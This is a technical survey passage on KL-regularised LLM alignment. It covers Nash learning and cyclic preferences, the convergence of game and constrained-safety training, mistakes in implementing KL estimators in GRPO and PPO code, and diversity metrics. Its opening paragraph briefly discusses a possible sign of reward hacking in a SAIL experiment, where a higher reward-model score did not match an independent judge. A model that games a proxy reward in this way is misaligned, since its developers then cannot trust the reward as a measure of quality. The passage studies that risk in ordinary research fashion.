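Wu and colleagues measured neither output diversity nor reward hacking. Measuring diversity requires several responses to each prompt, and a win rate against one dataset response is no substitute. Reward hacking could be checked by comparing the training reward model's scores with an independent judgement during training. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that this comparison is worth making. On LLaMA-3, their version of SAIL that trains against a reward model got a much higher reward than the version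 that relies on the policy's own preferences (2587 against 2051), but a slightly lower GPT-4 win rate (47% against 50%). The pattern was the same on Phi-3. However, the reward-model version scored higher for LLaMA-3 on MT-Bench, a separate set of 80 questions, so this is at most a hint of reward hacking. The tables in Wu and colleagues' newer paper contain no reward-model scores, so they can't be used to investigate it further.

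## When the objective is a game between policies or has safety constraints

The objectives in the previous sections give each policy a fixed value, which training tries to maximise. In Nash learning, by contrast, a policy's score depends on the policy it competes with, and both change during training. In constrained safety training, the score depends on the weight given to safety, which the algorithm keeps adjusting. Both are saddle-point problems, in which one side maximises a quantity while the other minimises it. Even with exact gradients, the policy can cycle instead of converging, and the usual remedy is to add a penalty.

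### Cyclic preferences

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A population can have such preferences even if no individual does. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equal groups of users, each with a firm opinion about only one pair of responses. Together they favour one response in each pair by two to one, and these preferences form a cycle.

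Methods that treat alignment as a game between policies replace the reward model with a preference model P(y ≻ y′), which gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

Suppose response A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, with a tie counting as half a win. The equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. It wins half the time against any opponent, because each response the opponent can give beats one of the three, loses to one and ties with one. Any other policy wins less than half the time against some response. For example, a policy that always gives A always loses to C.

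### Why training goes round in circles

Mirror descent, the standard algorithm, multiplies each response's probability by exp(η·P(y ≻ π)) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where η is the step size and P(y ≻ π) is how often y beats the current policy. With very small steps, ln π(y) changes at the rate P(y ≻ π) − ½. In the example, each response beats one other and loses to one other, so the rates for the three responses always add up to zero and the product of their probabilities never changes.

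If training starts from a reference policy of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the product of the three probabilities stays at 0.008, so training never reaches the uniform policy, whose product is 0.037. A is common at first, so C wins often and rises to 80%. B is then the best reply and rises to 80%, followed by A again. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a broad family of such algorithms keeps returning close to its starting point in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action. ("Regularized" refers to a term that smooths each player's choices but does not stop the cycling.) According to *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019), the dynamics conserve a kind of energy corresponding to the players' total distance from the equilibrium.

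Steps of realistic size make this worse. With a step size of 0.1, a policy near the uniform policy circles it in about 218 steps and ends each circuit about 9.5% further away. The average of all the policies visited approaches the equilibrium if the step size is suitable. But using that average means storing every past model and picking one at random for each response, which is impractical for large language models. So theorists want last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself converges.

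### How a KL term makes it settle

Munos and colleagues subtract τ·KL(π‖π_ref) from the policy's score and give its opponent the same penalty. The game still pushes the policy around the equilibrium, but the penalty also pulls it closer. With very small steps, the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the current policy shrinks at a rate of at least τ times its current value. Three algorithms extend this guarantee to steps of ordinary size.

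**Nash-MD**, from the same paper, mixes the current policy with the reference policy, then takes a mirror descent step from that mixture and against it. With a fixed step size η, the bound on the KL distance stalls at about 2η/τ. If the steps shrink at the right rate, the distance after T steps is at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}.$$

**Magnetic mirror descent** comes from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. Each update balances the win rate against two penalties, one for leaving a fixed "magnet" policy and one for leaving the current policy. With the reference policy as the magnet, it is

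$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \left\{ P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t) \right\}.$$

Sokota and colleagues prove linear convergence to a quantal response equilibrium, the equilibrium of the penalised game. In a version adapted to language models, each step multiplies the KL distance to equilibrium by 1/(1 + ητ). A smaller τ requires a smaller step size η. In the cyclic example, the step size must be below about 24τ, or the policy spirals outwards as before.

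**EGPO**, introduced in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025), takes a trial step, measures each response's win rate against the resulting policy, and uses those win rates to take the real step from the original policy. Using win rates from the trial step damps the rotation, so the step size doesn't have to shrink with τ. The KL distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per step, for any η up to 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. In the example with τ = 0.001, magnetic mirror descent needs about 58,000 steps to halve the distance near the equilibrium, even with the best step size. EGPO is guaranteed to halve the distance in 4,900 steps, although each step needs two sets of comparisons.

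The dependence on n matters much more for language models. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the KL distance has to fall from 0.5 to 0.01. EGPO's theorem guarantees this within about 280 steps when there are three possible responses and 78,000 steps when there are 1,000. Nash-MD's bound is 80,000 steps for any number of responses. A language model may have 10^500 possible responses, which makes EGPO's linear rate too slow to be useful and Nash-MD's nominally slower 1/T rate the better guarantee. Both theorems cover only tabular policies.

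### Where the penalised equilibrium lies

All three algorithms converge to the equilibrium of the penalised game. As *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) puts it, the original equilibrium, the reference policy and the coefficient jointly determine where the policy ends up. At that point,

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}.$$

This is the earlier formula for a reverse KL penalty, with the win rate in place of the reward. Since the win rate depends on π, the equation usually has to be solved numerically. The table gives the solutions for the cyclic example.

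| τ | Probabilities of A, B and C | How often the best reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 50.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.39, 0.19, 0.42 | 59.9% |
| 1 | 0.78, 0.07, 0.14 | 85.4% |
| Untrained reference policy | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 85.0% |

C is the best reply in every row with a penalty. At τ = 0.1, C is also the most common response, although the reference policy strongly favours A. The penalty keeps A too common, and C gains because it beats A. At τ = 1, training converges to exactly the point the theorem describes, but the trained policy is slightly easier to beat in the original game than the untrained one.

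For small τ, the best reply wins about 50% + 69%·τ of the time in this example, so the bias shrinks in proportion to τ. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet and a positive coefficient is also biased, and some opponent can always exploit the final policy by more than a fixed amount. Magnetic Preference Optimization and proximal-point methods reduce this bias by moving the reference policy during training.

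Zhou and colleagues also prove that EGPO gets within ε of the original equilibrium if the reference policy is uniform and τ is ε/(4 ln n). With ε = 0.1 and n = 10^500 responses, τ is about 0.00002. Training with a coefficient this small is very sensitive to noise, because the remaining error in their bound is proportional to 1/τ. In the three-response example, if each update estimates every response's win rate from 100 comparisons, the remaining KL distance could be as much as 0.22 at τ = 0.1 and 2.2 at τ = 0.01. The untrained reference policy is only 0.51 from the equilibrium, so at τ = 0.01 the theorem no longer guarantees any progress.

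Training can sometimes converge without a penalty. Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that an optimistic form of mirror descent, which anticipates the next step, reaches the original equilibrium at a linear rate after an initial phase. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. The cyclic example meets this condition, but it would no longer do so if we added one gibberish response that loses to everything else, and language models can produce many gibberish responses.

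### Evidence from language models

Munos and colleagues tested several versions of Nash-MD on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge. The version that gave the reference policy a weight of 0.125 in the opponent mixture won 60% of its comparisons with an RLHF baseline and 59% of those with a model trained by pure self-play. A model trained only to beat the reference policy won 15% against RLHF. The researchers did not tune the methods carefully, and they say the comparison with RLHF is not a fair test because the two approaches learned from different kinds of model.

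Zhou and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and for mirror descent on the penalised game, and 72% for Magnetic Preference Optimization. In direct comparisons with Magnetic Preference Optimization, EGPO won only 51% to 53% of the time. The same preference model supplied the training signal and judged the results, so the test could not detect reward hacking. The researchers also did not train an opponent to find the best reply to each policy, so the win rates do not show how close any policy is to an equilibrium.

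### Penalties other than KL

Much of the theory on learning these games from samples relies on the closed form that reverse KL provides. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* shows that the penalty only needs to be strongly convex. In its model, each response has d known features, and an unknown matrix determines which features beat which. The algorithm estimates the matrix and plays the equilibrium of the estimated game. For any penalty that is strongly convex in the probabilities, the policy's shortfall is then at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. Reverse KL and chi-squared both qualify. Forward KL also qualifies if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, but its convexity constant can be about as small as the smallest of those probabilities.

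The squared error again produces a fast rate. Over T comparisons, the total shortfall grows like (log T)²/τ, or like √T (up to logarithms) when τ is small. The fast rate also depends on d⁴ and on how well the comparisons cover the features. With 10 features, the best possible coverage and a million comparisons, the fast bound is smaller than the √T bound only if τ is above about 3.6, ignoring constants. With a billion comparisons, this threshold falls to 0.18. In the cyclic example, τ = 1 was enough to cancel the benefit of training. As before, the shortfall is measured relative to the penalised optimum, not the original one.

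### The effect on average user utility

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives a reason to keep the penalty besides provable convergence, though it applies to Nash learning and not to RLHF. The paper assumes that users differ in the utility, between 0 and 1, that they assign to each response. A user prefers x to y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger b means more decisive choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility available within a given KL distance of the reference policy to the average utility that the method achieves.

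For Nash learning, they prove that with unlimited data the distortion is at most

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

whatever the reference policy and the KL limit are. At b = 10 this is about 5, so users get at least a fifth of the best available average utility. If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee more.

RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at most the square of that number, or 25 at b = 10. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in b. Their construction has three responses:

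- A is worth 0.1 to most users and nothing to a small minority.
- B is worth 1 to the minority and nothing to everyone else.
- C is worth 1 to most users and nothing to the minority.

Suppose b is 10, the minority is one user in 5,000, and nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against C. A and B both almost always lose to C. But B wins 0.0245% of the time, because of the minority, and A wins 0.0223%, so the reward model scores B above A.

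Without a KL limit this mistake would be harmless, because RLHF would choose C. Suppose the reference policy almost never gives C and splits its probability between A and B. A KL limit of ln 2 then prevents the policy from giving C often, but allows it to give almost only A or almost only B. RLHF picks B, which has an average utility of 0.0002, although A's is 0.1, 500 times as much. Nash learning compares A with B directly and picks A, which wins 73% of the time.

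The result for Nash learning also holds with a KL penalty in place of a limit. The trained policy's average utility is then within the same factor of the average utility of any policy no further from the reference policy. The proof only needs the set of allowed policies to be closed and convex, so a chi-squared limit would also work. Developers who have other reasons to stay near the reference policy can do so with Nash learning without weakening this guarantee. But the guarantee does not show that a penalty raises utility, and it becomes trivial under a very strong penalty because the only policy left to compare against is the reference policy. It is unknown whether RLHF's distortion can be exponential when the compared responses come from the reference policy, as they commonly do.

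### Why constrained safety training oscillates

Safety training often has a main objective, such as helpfulness, and a separate safety requirement. Let g be a response's safety score minus the required level. The aim is to maximise reward minus the KL penalty while keeping the average of g at zero or above. Algorithms usually combine these into a Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

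where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the weight on safety. The policy changes to raise L and the multiplier changes to lower it, so λ rises while the policy is too unsafe and falls while it is safer than required.

The oscillation happens because the multiplier λ reacts late. λ keeps growing while the policy is too unsafe, so by the time the policy meets the requirement, λ is too high and makes the policy safer than required. Then λ falls until the policy is unsafe again. Averaging over past policies hides the oscillation without removing it. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mixture of policies can meet the constraint on average while individual policies in it violate the constraint badly. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that adjust λ this way often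 fail to converge for language models too. Its method instead optimises the model for the current λ before each change to λ.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a small example in which the problem is easy to calculate. An unsafe response earns a reward of 1 and a safe one earns 0. The policy may give the unsafe response at most 30% of the time, which is also how often the reference policy gives it. The best allowed policy is therefore the reference policy, and the correct multiplier is 1.

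Without the KL penalty, no multiplier makes a policy that is unsafe 30% of the time the only best choice. The best policy is always unsafe when λ is below 1 and always safe when λ is above 1, and at exactly 1 every policy is equally good. A KL penalty gives each λ a single best policy, which changes smoothly with λ. With β = 0.05, as in the paper, it still changes quickly, from unsafe 76% of the time at λ = 0.9 to 5% at λ = 1.1.

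Li, Ju and Shroff set both step sizes to 0.6 and found that ordinary updates diverged. In a local calculation, simultaneous updates also diverge, with the distance from the solution growing by about 2.3% per step. But when started near the solution, the same method would converge if the step size for λ were below about 0.24, or if it updated λ after the policy, using the policy's new probabilities. The KL penalty on the policy can therefore be enough by itself for convergence if the multiplier changes slowly.

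### Penalising the multiplier as well

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a term (τ/2)λ² that discourages large values of the multiplier λ. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the same idea. The Lagrangian is otherwise linear in λ, and the new term gives it curvature in λ too, so the final policy and multiplier converge.

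The extra term also changes what the policy converges to. The multiplier now stops changing when the average of g plus τλ is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] = -\tau\lambda.$$

Whenever λ is positive, the final policy misses the safety requirement by τλ. The shortfall is largest when safety conflicts most with the reward, because λ is largest then. The table shows the example above with this multiplier penalty added and the KL penalty and both step sizes unchanged.

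| Multiplier penalty τ | How often the final policy is unsafe (limit 30%) | Change in distance from that policy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | +2.3% |
| 0.01 | 31.0% | +2.0% |
| 0.05 | 34.9% | +1.1% |
| 0.1 | 39.8% | −0.1% |

At these step sizes, a penalty strong enough to stop the oscillation leaves a policy that is unsafe about 40% of the time. Smaller steps would allow a weaker penalty. Another remedy is to train with a stricter limit. With τ = 0.05, training with a limit of 25% produces a final policy that is unsafe exactly 30% of the time. Ding, Zhang and colleagues prove that adding such a margin can remove the violation.

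Choosing the margin requires an estimate of λ. One upper bound is the reward lost in moving from the best allowed policy to a known safe one, divided by how far the safe policy exceeds the requirement. In the example, if we use the always-safe policy and ignore the KL term, the bound is 0.3/0.3 = 1, which is the true value of λ. The bound will often be too high, which makes the model more cautious than necessary.

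The penalties can also shrink as the target accuracy ε gets stricter, but training then takes more steps. Lu and colleagues compare methods by how many policy gradients they need to get within ε of the best reward and of satisfying the constraint. Ding, Zhang and colleagues' method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶, and Lu and colleagues' method needs about 1/ε^3.5 if it starts from a good policy. At ε = 0.1, that is a million and about 3,200, ignoring constant factors. For log-linear policies, the features must also represent the relevant values to within about ε⁴, or 0.0001 at ε = 0.1, which is demanding.

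### Optimistic updates

Li, Ju and Shroff's algorithm avoids the multiplier penalty by first predicting the next policy and the next multiplier. It then updates the real policy using the predicted multiplier, and the real multiplier using the predicted policy. The multiplier can therefore start to fall before the policy overshoots, which damps the oscillation as EGPO's trial step does.

They prove that the policy and multiplier converge at a linear rate. Because nothing penalises the multiplier, the limiting policy meets the safety requirement exactly. The KL penalty remains, so this policy maximises reward minus KL among the policies that meet the requirement, and regularisation still biases its reward. The theorem assumes exact updates to every response's probability, a reference policy that gives every response a nonzero probability, and at least one policy that exceeds the safety requirement.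 For neural policies, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues also have an optimistic method that converges linearly with no penalty on either side, but it requires tabular policies and exact gradients.

Li, Ju and Shroff then trained a 7-billion-parameter model based on Alpaca, using public reward and safety models. They updated the policy with ordinary PPO. Only the multiplier update was optimistic, using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, so the experiment did not test the full algorithm in the theorem. The optimistic version met the safety requirement with competitive rewards, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. The researchers had deliberately chosen large step sizes that make the ordinary method unstable, so the result shows that the optimistic version handles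 such step sizes better, but not that it beats a well-tuned ordinary method. The same reward and safety models also scored the final responses, so the experiment measured compliance with a proxy for safety.

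## Checking that the training code applies the penalty that was analysed

A theorem about a reverse KL penalty applies to a training run only if the code follows that penalty's gradient, and much widely used code follows a different one. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this problem in several open-source projects and in the pseudocode of well-known papers. The error is easy to miss because the code can log the correct KL divergence while pushing the policy in the wrong direction or not at all.

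### Three estimators

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the responses the model generates. Let u = π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) for a sampled response y. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discussed the estimators now known as k1, k2 and k3:

$$k_1 = -\ln u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 (\ln u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \ln u.$$

If the samples come from π_θ, the average of k1 is the reverse KL divergence by definition. The average of k3 is the same, because the average of u is Σ π_θ·(π_ref/π_θ) = 1. The average of k2 approximates the reverse KL divergence only when the two policies are close.

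In the background section's example, a reference policy of (0.99, 0.01) becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the reverse KL is 1.61. k1 is −0.68 when the model gives A and 3.91 when it gives B, while k3 is 0.30 and 2.93. Both average 1.61, but k3 varies less and is never negative. k2 averages 3.94 instead. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) lists low variance and non-negativity as k3's advantages. These properties help in measuring the divergence, but training needs its gradient.

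### In the reward or in the loss

Lambert describes two conventions. PPO code traditionally subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt, adds the estimate to the loss. Both are still in use. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (November 2026), a paper on models that process images, subtracts the estimate from the reward for its PPO baseline and adds it to the loss for GRPO.

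The convention matters because the gradient of an average over the model's own samples has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta].$$

The first part reflects how θ changes the estimate for a given response, and the second reflects how θ changes which responses the model gives. If the code differentiates the estimate in the loss, it computes only the first part, because automatic differentiation does not go back through the sampling. If the code puts the estimate in the reward, it computes only the second part, because the algorithm treats rewards as fixed numbers.

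For k1, the first part is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla \ln \pi_\theta] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

So putting k1 in the loss adds noise but, on average, no penalty. The second part is therefore the whole gradient, which is why putting k1 in the reward is correct.

For k3, ∇u = −u∇ln π_θ, so ∇k3 = (1 − u)∇ln π_θ. The 1 contributes nothing on average, as before, which leaves

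$$-\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta).$$

This is the gradient of forward KL, which Tang and Munos call "reverse". The two parts must add up to the gradient of reverse KL, so putting k3 in the reward gives the gradient of reverse KL minus that of forward KL. Differentiating k2 in the loss gives exactly the gradient of reverse KL, even though k2's value is biased.

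The table shows how much this matters. The third column gives the size of the gradient with respect to A's score minus B's in the example above. The last column gives the exploit's share at the optimum in the earlier four-response example, with a coefficient of 0.305 in every row.

| KL term in the code | Penalty with that gradient | Pull towards the reference policy | Share of exploit D |
|---|---|---|---|
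| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | 1.15 | 7.5% |
| k1 in the loss | None | 0 | 100% |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | 0.49 | 80% |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | 0.66 | No optimum exists |
| k3 in the loss, ratio inverted | Half of chi-squared | 12.4 | 0.7% |

With k3 in the reward, the objective has no optimum because it rewards the policy for forward KL, which has no upper limit. The last row shows an easy mistake to make. *SeRL* (2025) prints all three estimators with π_θ/π_ref instead of π_ref/π_θ. Its code may well be right, but an implementation copied from the printed k3 would apply a chi-squared penalty.

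A theorem that assumes reverse KL therefore does not describe code with k3 in the loss. The optimum is now γπ_ref/(λ − r), so any proof that uses the exponential formula no longer applies. Tang and Munos confirmed this in a simulation with 100 possible responses, where the policy approached the forward KL optimum rather than the reverse KL one.

For single-token responses, using k3 in the loss applies a noisy version of the penalty that Wu and colleagues analysed for SAIL. Suppose the reference policy gives a response half the time and the trained policy gives it once in a thousand times. The term that should raise the response's probability has a weight of 500, but it acts only when the response is sampled, and 98% of the time a group of 16 samples doesn't include it.

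### Responses of more than one token

Language-model code usually computes the estimate for each token and sums the results. An early token affects which later tokens the model generates, and therefore the size of their penalties. When the penalty is a term in the loss, its gradient omits this effect. Tang and Munos point out that applying k3 this way does not give even part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

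In fact it is not the gradient of any function. In a two-token response, the pull on the second token's scores after a given first token depends on how often that first token is sampled, so it changes with the first token's scores. But the pull on the first token's scores does not change with the second token's. In a gradient these two rates of change would be equal, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. The update from k2 in the loss is not a gradient either. A proof that gradient ascent raises an objective at every step can't be applied directly to these two updates, because neither has an objective to raise.

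k1 in the reward avoids the problem if each token's update includes the penalties of all later tokens. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, add this sum of later log-ratios to GRPO directly.

### What GRPO optimises

GRPO takes each response's reward, subtracts the group's mean and, in the original version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where this leads, leaving aside clipping. For large groups, the policy settles at

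$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \dfrac{r(y) - \bar r}{\beta\sigma}},$$

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the policy itself. This is the forward KL optimum with γ = βσ. With pass-or-fail rewards, σ is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% but only 0.1 at 99%, so the penalty fades as the model becomes consistent.

Vojnovic and Yun give β = 0.04 as the default in TRL, a popular training library. With that value and a reference policy that passes 1% of the time, GRPO's stationary policy fails 0.16% of the time. With a fixed coefficient of 0.04, a forward KL penalty would leave a failure rate of 4%, and a reverse KL penalty would leave about one failure in 700 million.

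The division also changes the reward part of the objective. Yao and colleagues show that for pass-or-fail rewards GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the pass rate p. This curve bends upwards above p = ½, which can undo the curvature that the penalty was supposed to supply. Even with a correctly implemented reverse KL penalty, the objective bends upwards wherever

$$\frac{2p - 1}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}} > \beta,$$

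which at β = 0.04 means every pass rate above 52%. With the same 1% reference policy and β = 0.5, there is a local maximum at a pass rate of 38% and a higher one at 100%, and gradient ascent from the reference policy stops at the first. This particular trap disappears when β is below about 0.4, and most coefficients are much smaller. But a proof that relies on strict concavity in π fails at any β unless the code drops the division.

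Moving k1 into the reward does not help if the reward is then divided by the group's standard deviation. When every response in a group has the same task reward, the rewards differ only in their KL terms, and the division cancels β. The penalty then has the same strength at β = 0.001 as at β = 1. Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed when the normalised reward included the KL term.

Theory papers often analyse a simplified version of the algorithm used in practice. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* states that its version of GRPO differs from the original in reward normalisation, importance sampling and the KL penalty.

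### Responses from an older policy

So far we have assumed that the samples come from the current policy. In practice, developers generate a large batch of responses and make several updates with it, so most updates use responses from an older policy, π_old. Averages over those responses estimate neither KL divergence. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns users of the k3 function about this.

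Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, a paper at ICLR 2026, identified the missing factor in GRPO as the importance weight w = π_θ/π_old. Multiplying k3 by w before differentiating gives

$$\nabla(w\,k_3) = w\left[k_3 + (1 - u)\right]\nabla \ln \pi_\theta = w\,k_1\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta,$$

which averages to the gradient of reverse KL. The weight corrects the direction of the penalty as well as the age of the samples. It does so even on fresh samples, where w equals 1, because its derivative supplies the part that the loss was missing. If the code treats w as a constant, the gradient is that of forward KL again.

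*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, adopts this correction for stability. If the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.5, the old policy 0.1 and the current policy 0.001, k3 multiplies that token's gradient by 499 without the weight and by 0.06 with it. The correction works token by token, so it still leaves out each token's effect on later tokens.

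Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with corrected losses for both directions of KL. With one type of loss, their best checkpoints scored 52.1% (reverse KL) and 50.3% (forward KL) on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 47.4% for DAPO and 40.6% for GRPO. On the 2024 problems, forward KL scored higher than reverse KL, 59.6% to 57.8%. The new method also had its own clipping rule and periodically updated the reference policy, so these gains can't be attributed to the importance weight alone.

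### Experiments with each placement

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, at coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Their algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other responses and does not divide by the standard deviation, which avoids the normalisation problem.

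Both placements that should fail did. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. With k1 in the loss, some Qwen runs and all but one of the Llama runs were unstable. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty.

Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better models. The table shows its average relative advantage over k3 in the loss across three seeds, at a coefficient of 0.05.

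| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that placements with the correct gradient should be the default. Their evidence against the two unstable placements is strong. Their case for k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss is weaker, because the same coefficient does not make the two penalties equally strong. When a response that was common under the reference policy nearly disappears, going from 50% to 1%, forward KL pushes its probability back up 11 times as hard as reverse KL. Lower coefficients gave better results in both placements, so k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it restrained the model more. Consistent with this, the measured forward KL from the reference policy stayed lower with k3 in the loss. A fairer test would tune the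 coefficient separately for each placement.

Tang and Munos found little difference between k2-style and k3-style gradients in the loss while the policy stayed near its reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same mathematics problems, both earned similar rewards at a given KL distance. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting far from it. There the k3 gradient barely reduced reverse KL, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily. A long reinforcement learning run that moves far from its starting point is probably more like the second case.

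Whether a penalty helped depended on the setup. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on fresh samples to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best. When they trained it on arithmetic puzzles with samples from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old, training was unstable without a penalty, and either of the two stable placements steadied it with a coefficient of only 0.005.

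### Which recipes keep the term

*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a KL penalty towards a reference policy but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. It merges reasoning, agent and human-preference training into one stage, so a theorem that assumes a single penalty strength β would not describe that run.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, removes the KL term from its reinforcement learning stage. It reports that this allows less restricted updates without causing over-optimisation or instability, and describes the removal as common practice, citing GLM-4.5, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. A theorem that requires the KL term does not cover Olmo 3 or the GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax recipes mentioned earlier. Olmo 3 still uses clipping, but clipping does not give the objective a regularised optimum.

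The reason for dropping the term is sometimes practical. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics questions, left it out because the trained model and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of the two GPUs used. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses KL only to measure how far the policy has drifted, and from that decides how much to distrust the reward model.

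*Target Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end of a task, with errors rising during training. But the models were small and trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest samples. The result therefore supports using a penalty to stabilise repeated updates, not to keep the model close to a fixed reference policy.

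### A procedure for checking code

1. Find the line that computes the KL term. Note the estimator, which policy is on top in the ratio, and whether the result goes into the reward or the loss. In the library VeRL, for example, Shah and colleagues get k1 in the reward by setting `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`.
2. Run that line on a toy policy with two one-token responses. Set the reference policy to (0.99, 0.01), the trained policy to (0.5, 0.5), all task rewards to zero and the coefficient to 1, and turn off any division by the standard deviation. Average the gradient over many samples and compare it with the third column of the table of placements. The two policies need to be this far apart, because close to the reference policy forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient.
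3. Repeat the test with two-token responses, and compare the result with the exact gradient of the divergence between whole responses. A mismatch only here means that the code ignores later tokens.
4. Turn the normalisation back on and double the coefficient. If the KL part of the update does not double, the coefficient in the theorem is not the one in the code.
5. Generate samples from an older policy and check that the code multiplies the KL term by the importance weight. For a term in the loss, check that it differentiates the weight too.
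6. Read the configuration of the actual run. Confirm that the coefficient is above zero and constant, and that the reference policy stays fixed if the theorem assumes it does.

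## Testing the effect on diversity

A model trained with a correctly implemented penalty can still give nearly the same response every time. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes this. Some argue that the optimum of a KL-regularised objective is itself narrow, while others recommend a larger KL coefficient to preserve variety. They disagree partly because they compare the trained model with different things.

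### What the metrics measure

The usual test is to sample several responses to each prompt, score how much they differ, and average the scores over all prompts. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, and later studies have used similar numbers.

| Metric | What it measures | Main weakness |
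|---|---|---|
| EAD | Distinct sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for length | Rewording the same idea raises it |
| Embedding distance | Average distance between numerical representations of the responses' meaning | Less reliable for long responses and code |
| NLI diversity | How often responses contradict rather than imply each other | An incoherent model can score well |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different responses, from 1 up to the number sampled | Depends on the embeddings and the sample size |
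| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k attempts is correct | Ignores variety among correct answers |

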